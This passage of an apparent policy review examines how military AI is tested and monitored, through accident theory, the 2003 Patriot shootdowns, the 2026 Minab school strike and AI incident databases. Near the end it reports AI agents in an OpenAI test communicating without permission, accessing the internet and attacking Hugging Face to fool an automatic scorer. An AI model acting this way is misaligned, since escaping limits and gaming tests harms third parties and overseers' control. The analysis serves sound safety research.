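Some experimental evidence supports the concern about components. The review cites a study in which an attacker who combined two apparently safe models obtained unsafe output 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for either model alone. The study did not involve a military system, but it shows why a team of agents may be unsafe even if each agent was approved separately.

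The review's overall argument relies mostly on inference. Richard and colleagues compared the properties of agents with each test method's assumptions, but did not test an agent in the field. Classified programmes may also have solved some of these problems. The review is therefore good evidence about which arguments need support, but it cannot be used to estimate how inaccurate ordinary tests of a particular agent would be.

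### What testers could establish about Agent Network

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues quote its promise of "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". By their analysis, the documented methods cannot support a broad claim that such a system will behave well in the field. They think four narrower kinds of claim are still possible if the methods mature. Applied to Agent Network, these might look as follows:

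| Narrower claim | Possible version for Agent Network | Evidence that testers could gather |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is suitable for a limited role | It suggests where to move air-defence units in one theatre, using a fixed list of sources | Exercises that cover the expected conditions, including jamming and false reports |
| Testers can recognise a bad path | An option fails if it relies on an outdated report | Logs of each source and tool, which experts mark step by step |
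| A separate checker blocks forbidden actions | No order goes out without an officer's approval | Repeated attempts to get round the checker |
| Results vary within known limits | The same situation leads to similar options | Repeated runs from the same starting memory |

Each claim needs enough tests of its own. If testers run one exercise 20 times and never see an unacceptable option, the true rate of unacceptable options in that exercise could still be as high as 14%. Testers would learn almost nothing from those runs about a different exercise.

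The checker is the easiest part to assure, because a computer can enforce the rule "no order without approval". The checker cannot rule out bad options, because no formula identifies them, just as no formula separates soldiers from civilians.

Richard and colleagues do not assess human supervision. Evidence about it comes from experiments with people, which their collection of practices did not cover. They add that judging whether an operator trusts a system too much requires first measuring how well the system normally performs. The omission of supervision is a large gap for Agent Network, since the Pentagon has promised oversight as well as testing.

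Testers could adapt the planted-error method to fill part of the gap, but they would have to plant errors in the source reports as well as in the finished options. A commander who sees three options may spot a mistake in one, but cannot notice a better fourth option that the agents discarded.

### How long a test result lasts

War on the Rocks reports that developers update leading models every few weeks, while authorisation to run a system on a government network can take 12 to 18 months. A model updated every six weeks would change at least eight times during that process. The Pentagon's rule that it should adopt new models within 30 days of release makes the mismatch worse.

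Earlier test results still have some value after a system is updated. Testers can give both versions the same inputs and compare them as they would compare live trials with simulated ones. The new version's failure rate is at most the old version's rate plus the share of inputs that the old version passes and the new one fails. Two versions of an image classifier must give different answers on those inputs, so testers can put an upper limit on that share by counting how often the answers differ, which does not require an answer key.

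This works less well for language models because one version can give different answers to the same prompt. DeepSeek gave five matching answers on only a quarter of the crisis prompts, so many differences between an old and a new DeepSeek would reflect only normal variation between runs. Testers first have to measure that variation, then look for a change that exceeds it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in seriously wrong answers from 2% to 4%, they would need to mark about 1,140 independent answers from each version.

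Some changes should always lead to a retest, such as a new model version, new standing instructions, an added tool or data source, or a move to another theatre. The same applies when another agent joins the team, even if that agent has passed its own tests. The size of the retest can depend on the change. Richard and colleagues suggest plans that approve a limited range of changes in advance, as US regulators do for medical devices.

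Changes to an agent's memory are harder to handle because no one declares them. In one of the review's scenarios, an agent keeps a record of ships at sea and passes it from one watch to the next. The agent mixes its own guesses with actual sightings, and the officer taking over cannot tell them apart. The software version stays the same, so the usual process would not prompt a retest. Testers would need to set an expiry date for their results or retest when the agent's behaviour changes by a specified amount.

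No one has established what that amount should be, and US acquisition guidance offers little help. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed a hypothetical AI programme through the Pentagon's main process for buying software. They found that guidance was weak or missing on when to retrain a model, how to trace its versions and how to manage a decline in performance, though supplementary documents fill some of the gaps.

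### What monitoring in service can detect

Monitoring software can record which sources an agent consults, how many steps it takes and how often officers reject its options. A sudden change in any of these is fairly easy to detect. For example, if an agent stops checking an allied radar network that it used to check on every task, the change will appear in the logs.

The logs will not show whether the agent was right to stop using the radar, which would be sensible if it had broken down. To find the cause, investigators can replay the task with the recorded tool responses and change the agent's memory to see whether its behaviour changes. This requires records of where each item in memory came from, which few systems keep.

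Gradual changes are easier to miss. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the rejection rate rises by more than three percentage points from one week to the next. If the rate rises by two points a week, it will be 20 points higher after ten weeks without an alarm. An enemy who learned the threshold could also try to keep the effects of an attack below it.

Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the system that passed its tests and giving it a sample of the live inputs the working system receives. Testers can then compare the working system with a fixed reference instead of with its behaviour the week before. They can examine the cases where the two differ, though a difference does not prove that the working system is worse, since it may have learned something useful that the frozen copy lacks.

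Comparing the agent with a frozen copy of itself does not reveal errors that were there from the start. If the agent has always misread one type of logistics report, both versions will misread it the same way and the comparison will not flag the error. To find such errors, staff have to check a sample of the agent's past recommendations against what later turned out to be true.

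## What do accident investigations find that testing missed?

Testers have to guess which conditions will matter, but accident investigators start from a failure that has already happened. They can trace it back through the equipment, the crew and the crew's orders, and they sometimes find that an earlier test nearly revealed the fault.

NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in December 1999. Sensors in the lander's legs were meant to signal touchdown so that the software could shut off the engines. A review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (2000) concluded that the legs had probably set off the sensors when they unfolded, about 1,500 metres up. The software stored this false signal and, when it began checking for touchdown at 40 metres, found the signal and shut off the engines. Engineers had tested the unfolding legs on the ground, but with the sensors wired incorrectly, and they did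 not repeat the test after correcting the wiring.

### A chain of events or a failure of control

The most familiar way to analyse such a loss is as a chain of events. Investigators list the events in order and, for each one, ask whether the crash would have happened without it. Removing any one of them would have saved the lander, and the easiest to remove was the stored signal, which a line or two of code could have cleared.

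This helps engineers repair the next lander, but it is less useful for predicting a different accident. Investigators also have to choose where the chain of events begins, because they can usually trace each event to an earlier one. They can be tempted to stop at the last person who could have acted and report human error.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, proposed an alternative in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a failure of control. It has three main ideas:

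- **Safety constraints** are conditions that must always hold, such as "the engines run until the lander is on the ground".
- **A control structure** is the set of controllers that enforce those constraints. A controller gives commands and receives feedback, and it can be a program, an operator, a commander or a ministry.
- **A process model** is a controller's picture of what it controls. The lander's software had a wrong one, since it registered a landing that had not happened.

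Investigators who use STAMP ask why each controller's commands made sense given its understanding of the system, and why feedback did not correct that understanding. For the lander, these questions lead to the software requirements. Engineers knew that the legs could produce false signals, but the requirements did not mention them, so the programmers had no reason to guard against them. The sensors and the software both worked as specified, so each would have passed separate tests.

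If the control structure has enough levels, an investigator using STAMP can find a fault in every office, and the method does not rank the faults by importance. Leveson would probably answer that the aim is to find everything worth fixing. That is fair, but an organisation with a limited budget still has to choose which faults to fix.

### Looking for the accident before it happens

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies the same ideas before anything goes wrong. Analysts used it on the neural-network flight controller with runtime assurance. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps, which the example of an air-defence battery can illustrate.

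1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here one loss is the death of friendly aircrew, and the hazard is that the battery fires at a friendly aircraft.
2. They draw the control structure. A headquarters gives orders to a crew, the crew supervises the fire-control software, and the software commands the launchers. Radar tracks and identification signals come back as feedback.
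3. They take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities, which the table applies to the command to fire.
4. For each unsafe command, they work out why a controller might give it.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example for the command to fire |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The battery lets a real missile through |
| Someone gives it when it causes harm | The battery fires at an aircraft that the software has labelled a missile |
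| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The battery fires before the aircraft has had time to identify itself |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The battery stays in automatic mode after the attack has ended |

The fourth step produces the tests. The software might label an aircraft a missile because its rules are too broad, or a friendly aircraft might fail to identify itself because its transponder is broken. Testers can fly friendly aircraft past the battery with their transponders off and see what the software and crew do.

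The US Missile Defense Agency tried STPA on its ballistic missile defence system, as Pereira, Lee and Howard described in 2006. Leveson reports in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that the analysts found so many ways an interceptor could be launched by accident that the agency delayed deployment by six months to fix them. In many of the scenarios, every component worked as designed. The delay is good evidence that officials found the scenarios credible, but it does not show how many of them would have happened.

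STPA also depends heavily on where analysts draw the system boundary. If they include only the battery and its crew, they will not ask what happens when headquarters gives an ambiguous order.

### Whether careful organisations can prevent such accidents

STAMP assumes that better controls can prevent accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted this for some systems. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that two properties together make serious accidents inevitable in the long run. One is interactive complexity, where parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. The other is tight coupling, where one event leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, not because they are frequent.

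His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but a light on the control panel suggested the valve had closed. The light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

Perrow's argument also applies to testers' remedies, because an extra alarm or backup is another part that can interact with the rest of the system. He concluded that no practical improvement would make nuclear power or nuclear weapons safe enough, and that society should abandon both.

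A group at Berkeley replied by studying organisations that ran dangerous technology with few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) examined flight operations on US aircraft carriers, where crews were young and changed constantly, yet trained all the time, watched each other's work and let people close to a problem make decisions about it. Later writers often tell of a sailor who reported losing a tool on the deck of the carrier *Carl Vinson*. Officers sent airborne aircraft to bases on land until someone found the tool, and commended the sailor at a ceremony the next day.

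Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected the record to favour the Berkeley group but found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. Someone had been running a test tape of a simulated attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators mistook the combination for a real missile. The test was meant as a safeguard but helped cause the false alarm, as Perrow would predict. However, no accident ended in a nuclear explosion, so the Berkeley group could also cite this history as support.

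Perrow's theory and the Berkeley group's are both hard to disprove. A supporter of Perrow can say that any safe system has just not had its accident yet, and a supporter of the Berkeley group can say after any accident that the organisation had stopped being reliable. Leveson and colleagues argued in 2009 that both theories also confuse reliability with safety. They pointed to the Mars lander, which was lost even though its software did what its specification required.

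The theories are still useful for deciding what to change. Perrow's suggests allowing more time to intervene, for instance by making a weapon wait before it fires. The Berkeley work suggests checking whether bad news reaches someone who can act on it. Testers can do this by planting some bad news and tracking who receives it.

### Two friendly aircraft in eleven days

A US Army Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. It can find a target, classify it and fire with little human involvement, because the crew may have less than a minute to respond to an incoming missile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft.

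The first was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March. Both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died. Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004. According to the board, the Patriot's computer had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed the missile was heading for them and fired in self-defence.

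The computer classified objects by how they flew. The board found that its criteria were generic, covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and should have been much tighter, based on the known threat in Iraq. Broad criteria catch more missiles but also mistake more aircraft for missiles, just as a low confidence threshold gave the missile-site classifier more false alarms.

A friendly aircraft identifies itself with a transponder, which replies to a coded radio signal. The Tornado's transponder did not reply. The board thought that it had probably lost power, and that the cockpit might have shown no warning. The transponder could have used an encrypted code or a simpler unencrypted one, but nobody had loaded the unencrypted codes into the Patriot battery, so the battery could not use them as a backup way to identify the aircraft.

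An aircraft's failure to answer was also weak evidence that it was an enemy. If 1% of friendly aircraft failed to answer, ten of every 1,000 friendly flights would be silent. Because the Iraqi air force did not fly during the war, every silent aircraft would have been friendly.

The battery was operating alone, with its communications equipment still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through another battery, and had no wider picture of the aircraft around them.

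The crew had completed their training, but it focused on recognising generic threats and did not teach them enough about the threats specific to Iraq or about spotting false alarms. They had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

The control view shows why the crew's decision to press the button was reasonable given what they could see. The computer reported a missile, the transponder check seemed to confirm it, and nobody else could correct them. A chain-of-events analysis could stop at the crew's decision without explaining it.

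The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18. A Patriot battery shot it down near Karbala on 2 April, killing Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, concluded that Patriot crews had mistaken his jet for an Iraqi ballistic missile. The defence analyst Paul Scharre writes instead in *Army of None* (2018) that there was no ballistic missile, and that the false track on the screen may have come from interference between Patriot radars. In his account, the interceptors flew towards the false track and happened to find White's jet.

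Scharre's account also explains why a battery fired without an order. After the Tornado shootdown, units had put their launchers on standby as a precaution, so a battery could not fire at once. When the track appeared, the headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the battery was still in automatic firing mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The precaution had created a new way to fail, because an order meant to prepare the launchers could now trigger firing. STPA is designed to find this kind of combination, although it is much easier to see with hindsight.

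### What earlier Patriot tests had shown

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record in January 2005. The system had done well at its main job, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, at least eight of them successfully.

Patriot's rate of hitting friendly aircraft depends on whether it is measured per engagement or per chance for error. Two of eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft, or 18%. But the board pointed out that allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties among about 60 Patriot units. If every unit had observed every sortie once, there would have been about 2.5 million chances for error, and two shootings would be a rate below one in a million. Both figures are correct, but the second is the one that should matter to a pilot. To show in advance that the rate was below one in a million, testers would have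 needed about three million observations without a shooting.

The underlying faults were far more common, and tests had already found them. The board said the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly in the war, which was no surprise because many training exercises had shown the same thing. It was puzzled that nobody had worked hard enough to fix the system. It also found that Patriot units and other radars could not reliably share and match their tracks, and that crews had learned to trust the software in a largely automatic system.

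John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot since its early years, reached similar conclusions about classification. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he wrote that operational tests had shown misclassified tracks long before the war, but the problem was never satisfactorily fixed. He thought the Patriot's good reputation after the 1991 Gulf War had made the Army complacent. The Army had called for an investigation of the human side of the shootings after a general at its air-defence centre worried that crews trusted the machine without question.

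Hawley identified two main causes. First, designers and commanders had added automation without considering what would be left for people to do. People are bad at watching a screen for hours and then overruling it within seconds. Second, training consisted of rote drills. A crew could pass by carrying out the steps quickly and in the right order, without learning when the computer was likely to be wrong, so a test could produce an excellent score and still measure the wrong skill. Experiments on automation bias similarly found that people can agree with good advice without being able to recognise bad advice.

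Hawley's evidence is strongest on why crews failed to catch the errors. It cannot show that a better-trained crew would have held fire when it had a minute to decide and an apparent missile was approaching. That crew would still have received no reply from the Tornado's transponder and had only an indirect radio link to its headquarters.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the causes are known mainly from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists. The fullest account is a Bloomberg report, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

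Sources give different death tolls. The most careful count comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts. According to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and put the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media settled on 168. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, attributes a higher figure of 168 children and 14 teachers to the same media. The difference may come from confusion over whether the 168 includes adults.

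The building had once been part of a neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, but satellite images show it becoming a school. A Washington Post analysis carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that it gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area by 2017. The Los Angeles Times reports that an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. International Business Times UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'* reports that surveillance showed dozens of people in the courtyard in December 2025.

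The US target record still described it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) adds that analysts reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database. Unlike the sailor's report of a lost tool on the *Carl Vinson*, which reached people who could stop flying, the analyst's correct report went into a system that the people choosing targets did not use.

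The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the database, MIDB, as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing weaknesses in 2020.

### How a wrong record passed every review

The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, so planners had only days to assess and approve the more than 1,000 targets that US forces hit in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that the Maven Smart System had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Maven processed the school's record with the others and included the school among the recommended targets for the first day.

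Analysts were meanwhile trying to update old records, starting with mobile missiles and aircraft that threatened American forces and leaving fixed sites for last. That order makes sense if the only danger is missing an enemy weapon, but it is poor for avoiding civilian deaths because the record of a fixed site can become outdated when a building's use changes.

Yet a building is also the easiest kind of target to check, because it doesn't move. If comparing old and new pictures of a site and searching public sources took two hours, 20 analysts working ten hours a day could check 1,000 sites in ten days. The information about the school had been available for about a decade. In Perrow's terms, the process was tightly coupled because of the timetable, not the target itself. In the Patriot cases, by contrast, the crews believed that a missile was already in the air.

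The target passed several human reviews. The New Indian Express lists intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders among those who handle a target, and reports that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high throughout. Several reviews give strong protection only if they are independent. Suppose that five reviewers each have a 60% chance of noticing a wrong record. If they work from separate evidence, the error gets past all five about 1% of the time. If they all rely on the same file, five reviews may catch no more errors than one, and the error gets through 40% of the time.

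The more technical checks also depended on someone already being suspicious. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that people usually review targets chosen in advance again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they see an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision to compare satellite images. But reviewers with only outdated information had little reason to see an anomaly. Target vetting, a procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, was optional, and The Decoder reports that it was unclear whether anyone had used it.

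Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut another safeguard, the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, by roughly 90%. The team at Central Command went from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the school before the strike. The officials told Bloomberg that this was partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. The Associated Press quotes a former member of another Pentagon office as saying that the cuts also stopped work on updating lists of protected sites such as schools. A review might not have caught the mistake, especially if it had used the same records.

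### The dispute over AI's role

Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It was unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

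Both claims can be true, because Maven may have worked as the contract required while its users believed that it did more. People familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that such misunderstandings are not uncommon. A chain-of-events analysis might clear the software because no component had malfunctioned. An investigator using STAMP would treat the users' misunderstanding of the software as a failure of control, and would ask who had trained them and what the screen showed.

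The former officials who spoke to Albergotti in March instead blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists over many years. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites officials who told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and called the strike "human error in wartime". The history of the database supports them. The Decoder notes that in the mid-2010s, well before the Maven Smart System became central to American operations, some US target data in Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

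According to Aydogan's summary of CNN's reporting, the target-development platform contained alerts that the information needed checking, but commanders set them aside to move quickly, which would make the commanders more directly responsible. International Business Times UK adds that both MIDB and MARS carried these warnings. This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account of staff who waited for Maven to warn them. Perhaps the people who saw the alerts did not work in Maven, or perhaps the alerts did not carry over from one system to the other. Reporters have not settled this, and the remedy depends on the answer. Engineers can add an alert that never reached the screen, but another alert may not help if commanders saw the first one and went ahead.

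Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can compare images and search public information more thoroughly than people can. A later experiment casts some doubt on this. Vals, a company that evaluates AI, gave several models satellite photographs of the Minab site from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark military targets. In the photographs, a wall already separated the school from the base. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, more often than any other model, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*.

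The testers counted any box that covered the school, so a model that drew one large box around the whole compound would have scored the same as one that picked out the school. There is no evidence that any of these models was used this way in the strike. Albergotti's sources also had a different task in mind, comparing old and new images for changes. Still, the experiment shows that giving recent images to a general-purpose model would not have been a reliable safeguard.

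Nobody has produced evidence that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. The wrong record was years older than the war, and people had repeatedly failed to correct it. It is less clear whether Maven made the error harder to catch by increasing the number of targets per reviewer and giving staff false confidence. Bloomberg's sources are closer to the investigation than Albergotti's sources, who spoke a month before the inquiry's report went to Central Command for review. But all of them are anonymous, and officials may have reasons to blame a contractor, while former officials may have reasons to defend a programme they built. Maven's logs could settle much of this if they show whether the age of the record was visible and how long each reviewer had the file open.

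*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports a view between the two from former officials, who say that the AI-supported systems largely did what they were programmed to do, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. Maven would have passed a test of its speed, and that result would have encouraged the confusion.

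Hindustan Times reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The mission said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. This legal finding concerns what commanders should have done, whichever software they used.

The official report could answer some of these questions, but its release has been delayed repeatedly. Investigators submitted it in April 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes a plan to wait until after the US elections of 3 November, and says that draft bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. On 22 November the causes were still officially unexplained, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item that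 draws on The Atlantic. By contrast, after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details of how it happened within a month.

### Which tests would have caught the failures?

The Patriot and Maven failed in similar ways, although the Patriot's classifier used hand-written rules and Maven combines many data sources with several kinds of AI. In both cases, a label was wrong, the people reviewing it lacked independent evidence, and the system gave them little reason to doubt the label.

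For each cause that investigators and journalists have reported, the table compares a test of the model alone with a test of the whole system, including its crew, databases, communications and headquarters.

| Failure | Test of the model alone | Test of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot's missile criteria also fitted a descending aircraft | Yes, with recorded flights of friendly aircraft | Yes |
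| A friendly aircraft did not identify itself | No | Yes, and exercises had already shown the problem |
| "Ready" meant "fire" in automatic mode | No | Only if the headquarters took part |
| The record called a school a military site | No, because the model would take the record as given | Only if testers compared records with the real sites |
| The 2019 note never reached the target database | No | Yes, if testers planted a note and followed it |
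| Staff expected Maven to flag old data | No | Yes, if testers planted old records |
| Commanders set aside warnings to save time | No | Perhaps, in an exercise with real time pressure |
| The civilian-harm team shrank from ten to one | No | Only if the test used the reduced staff |
| Officials knew of a weakness and left it in place | No | No |

Only the first failure would have been easy to find by testing the software alone. Most public argument about Maven is about how accurately it recognises objects, which may have had nothing to do with Minab. If the target came from a database and no recognition software analysed the building, even perfect object recognition would not have helped.

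Whole-system tests do much better in the table, but most of those entries assume the tests include details that testers often leave out. A Patriot exercise with one battery in good radio contact would have missed both the isolation of the battery that shot down the Tornado and any interference between several radars. A useful test of Maven would have planners work at wartime speed from a list of real sites, including some whose records testers know are out of date. Analysts would then enter corrections in every tool they normally use, and testers would count how many reached the target list.

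Such a test would still be valid only for the organisation as it was when tested. Pentagon rules on retesting usually concern changes to software or data, but losing nine of the ten people who look for civilian harm can change a targeting system as much as a new model can. If an assurance case for Maven had relied on that team's review, the staff cuts should have invalidated the case.

The last row is the most troubling because testers had already found what was wrong. Exercises had exposed the Patriot's identification problems years before it shot down the Tornado, and the Government Accountability Office warned about the target database six years before Minab. In both cases, officials with the money and authority to make repairs needed to act next.

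Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function has already caught some anomalies. To judge whether it makes strikes safer, testers also need to know how many anomalies it misses and whether staff check less carefully because of it. Suppose that 50 target records are out of date and that staff working without the function catch half, leaving 25. If staff stop checking once they have the function, an 80% catch rate would leave 10, but a 40% catch rate would leave 30, which is worse than not having it.

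## Can records of past incidents predict the next failure?

An investigation can explain one accident, but a collection of reports can show which causes recur. It can also include near misses, events in which a system almost contributed to harm, and these usually far outnumber accidents.

Suppose a fleet of drones has 400 near misses and two accidents in one year, then 300 near misses and one accident in the year after a software update. The drop in accidents could easily be luck, but a drop this large in near misses would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. This assumes that near misses are independent of each other, that the drones fly as much as before, and that crews are just as willing to report them.

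Records also let testers check whether they are testing the right things. If half of a system's reported failures happen while control passes from the machine to a person, but only one trial in fifty includes such a handover, the testers should run more trials with handovers.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

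The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, passes on such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, whose analysts remove the names, look for patterns and alert people who can fix the hazard. The scheme works largely because it removes reasons to keep quiet. NASA cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

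Aviation also has compulsory reporting. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) describes how companies must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately after an accident. The board investigates, and the FAA can then change the rules. After the crash of Colgan flight 3407, for example, the FAA raised the minimum experience for co-pilots from 190 flight hours to 1,500.

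A military could copy NASA's confidential reporting scheme by letting analysts report near misses to an office outside their chain of command. But it would probably hear about a smaller share of errors than NASA does, because an analyst may never learn that a detector missed a missile launcher, while a pilot who descends too early usually finds out.

### Six ways that AI leads to harm

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, is the best-known public collection of AI incidents. It has collected cases of harm and near misses since November 2020, relying on journalists instead of confidential reports. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, counts more than 1,200 incidents, 279 of them added since the start of 2025.

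Hoffmann's employer, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had already classified more than 200 of these incidents. For each one, researchers traced the "chain of harm", the events between a system's deployment and the harm that followed. A case counted as AI harm only if the system's behaviour was directly linked to it. Hoffmann looked for patterns that recurred in these chains and identified six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional:

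| Mechanism | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design: the developer intends the harm | Apps that make fake sexual images of real people | Bans, or strict limits where society accepts the harm, as in war |
| Misuse: a user does harm against the developer's wishes | State-backed hackers used ChatGPT for phishing | Controls on outputs and on who gets access |
| Attack: someone subverts the system | Users tricked chatbots into giving criminal instructions | Designs that do not rely on a single input |
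| AI failure: the system makes errors or is biased | Arkansas software miscalculated care hours for over 19% of the people in a home-care programme | Better testing, and a way to appeal |
| Failure of human oversight: people do not catch the error | Software flagged 97% of recordings from an English test as suspicious, and reviewers ruled more than half of those tests invalid | Displays and procedures that suit human attention |
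| Integration harm: the system works, but using it has harmful side effects | Chicago police answering a gunfire detector's alerts reached emergency callers later | Studying the likely effects before deployment |

The first 200 or so cases were not randomly selected, so Hoffmann checked the categories on a random sample of 200. AI failure was the most common mechanism, with 89 cases. In 48 cases she could not tell whether a developer had built a harmful system or a user had misused an ordinary one. An incident could involve several mechanisms. In the Patriot shootings, for example, the software misclassified an aircraft and the crew did not catch the error.

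Allowing for sampling error, the sample suggests that between 38% and 51% of the database's entries involve AI failure. The coding adds more uncertainty, because Hoffmann gives no figure for how often two coders agreed and generally treated harm as unintentional when the evidence was unclear.

The categories help prevention most by showing what a safeguard will miss. Better accuracy tests would reduce AI failures, but they would not have revealed the problem in Chicago, because a detector could recognise every gunshot correctly and still draw officers away from emergency calls. An army could have the same problem with a drone detector if its patrols spent their time checking alerts.

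Hoffmann also argues that a model's computing power is a poor guide to its risk, because many of the cases involve simple, single-purpose systems. These cases show that simple systems can do serious harm, but not how their risk per use compares with that of more powerful models, because nobody knows how often people use either kind.

### How reports can rise while risk falls

The number of entries in a database depends on three things:

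entries = number of uses × failure rate × share of failures that reach the database

Suppose that a system becomes safer while more people start using it and journalists pay it more attention:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Failures | 100 | 500 |
| Share reported | 20% | 30% |
| Database entries | 20 | 150 |

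Database entries rise more than sevenfold even though each use is half as likely to fail. The number of failures still rises fivefold, which matters to anyone who has to deal with the harm. But a commander deciding whether to use the system tomorrow needs the failure rate, which can't be calculated from the database because it doesn't include the number of uses or the share of failures that are reported.

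That share also varies between kinds of failure. Hoffmann warns that press coverage favours cases that attract attention, so less noticeable ones, such as integration harm, are probably under-represented. Some harms, such as a gradual loss of skill, may never produce a distinct event to report.

Military secrecy makes the gaps larger. The database has an entry on Lavender, the AI system that Israel reportedly used to select targets in Gaza, but the entry exists because journalists found out about the system. An armed force can count the images its detectors process and the missions its drones fly, so it could use its own records to calculate incident rates that outsiders can't.

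The number of recorded incidents can rise just because people start looking for them. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had attacked another company, other developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*).

### AI agents that attacked real systems during tests

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly trying to learn how the test's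 automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

The attack went on for days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. The main dates appear in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent communicating without permission, and cases of forbidden internet access |
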